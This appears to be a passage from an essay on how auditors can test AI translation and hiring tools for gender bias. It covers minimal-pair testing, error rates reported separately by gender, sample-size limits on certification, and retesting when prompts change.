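Which reading is right matters to an auditor who has to certify that a product treats men and women alike. If bias is a stable disposition, the auditor can test the underlying model once, with enough varied prompts to average out the noise, and the result will apply to every product built on it. If each context produces its own bias, the certificate can cover only the product as tested, including its instructions, its languages and the kind of text that users give it. If the mixed account is right, a benchmark can reveal an association worth investigating, but the auditor can't certify anything from a good score, because the association may have a stronger effect in another task.

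For a translation tool, the auditor could collect real texts that state a person's gender, make a minimal pair from each by switching that gender, and count the pairs in which the tool gets the gender right in both versions. The sample should include English written by learners if learners will use the tool. The auditor should also report error rates for women and men separately, because an overall error rate of 10 percent on a balanced sample could mean no errors for men and 20 percent for women.

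The sample size limits what the auditor can promise. If a tool makes no errors on n independent texts, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so an error-free result on 300 texts supports a claim of "under 1 percent". This calculation accounts only for chance in drawing the texts, so the claim may not hold if customers later use the tool for a different kind of document.

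Pronoun accuracy matters little for a hiring tool. A system could call every female applicant "she" and still rank her lower, or describe her as warm where it would call a man ambitious. An auditor would need to submit the same applications with only the gender changed, using the employer's own prompt, and compare the rankings and written assessments. If the employer later changes that prompt, even to add an instruction to avoid gender bias, the auditor should repeat the comparison.
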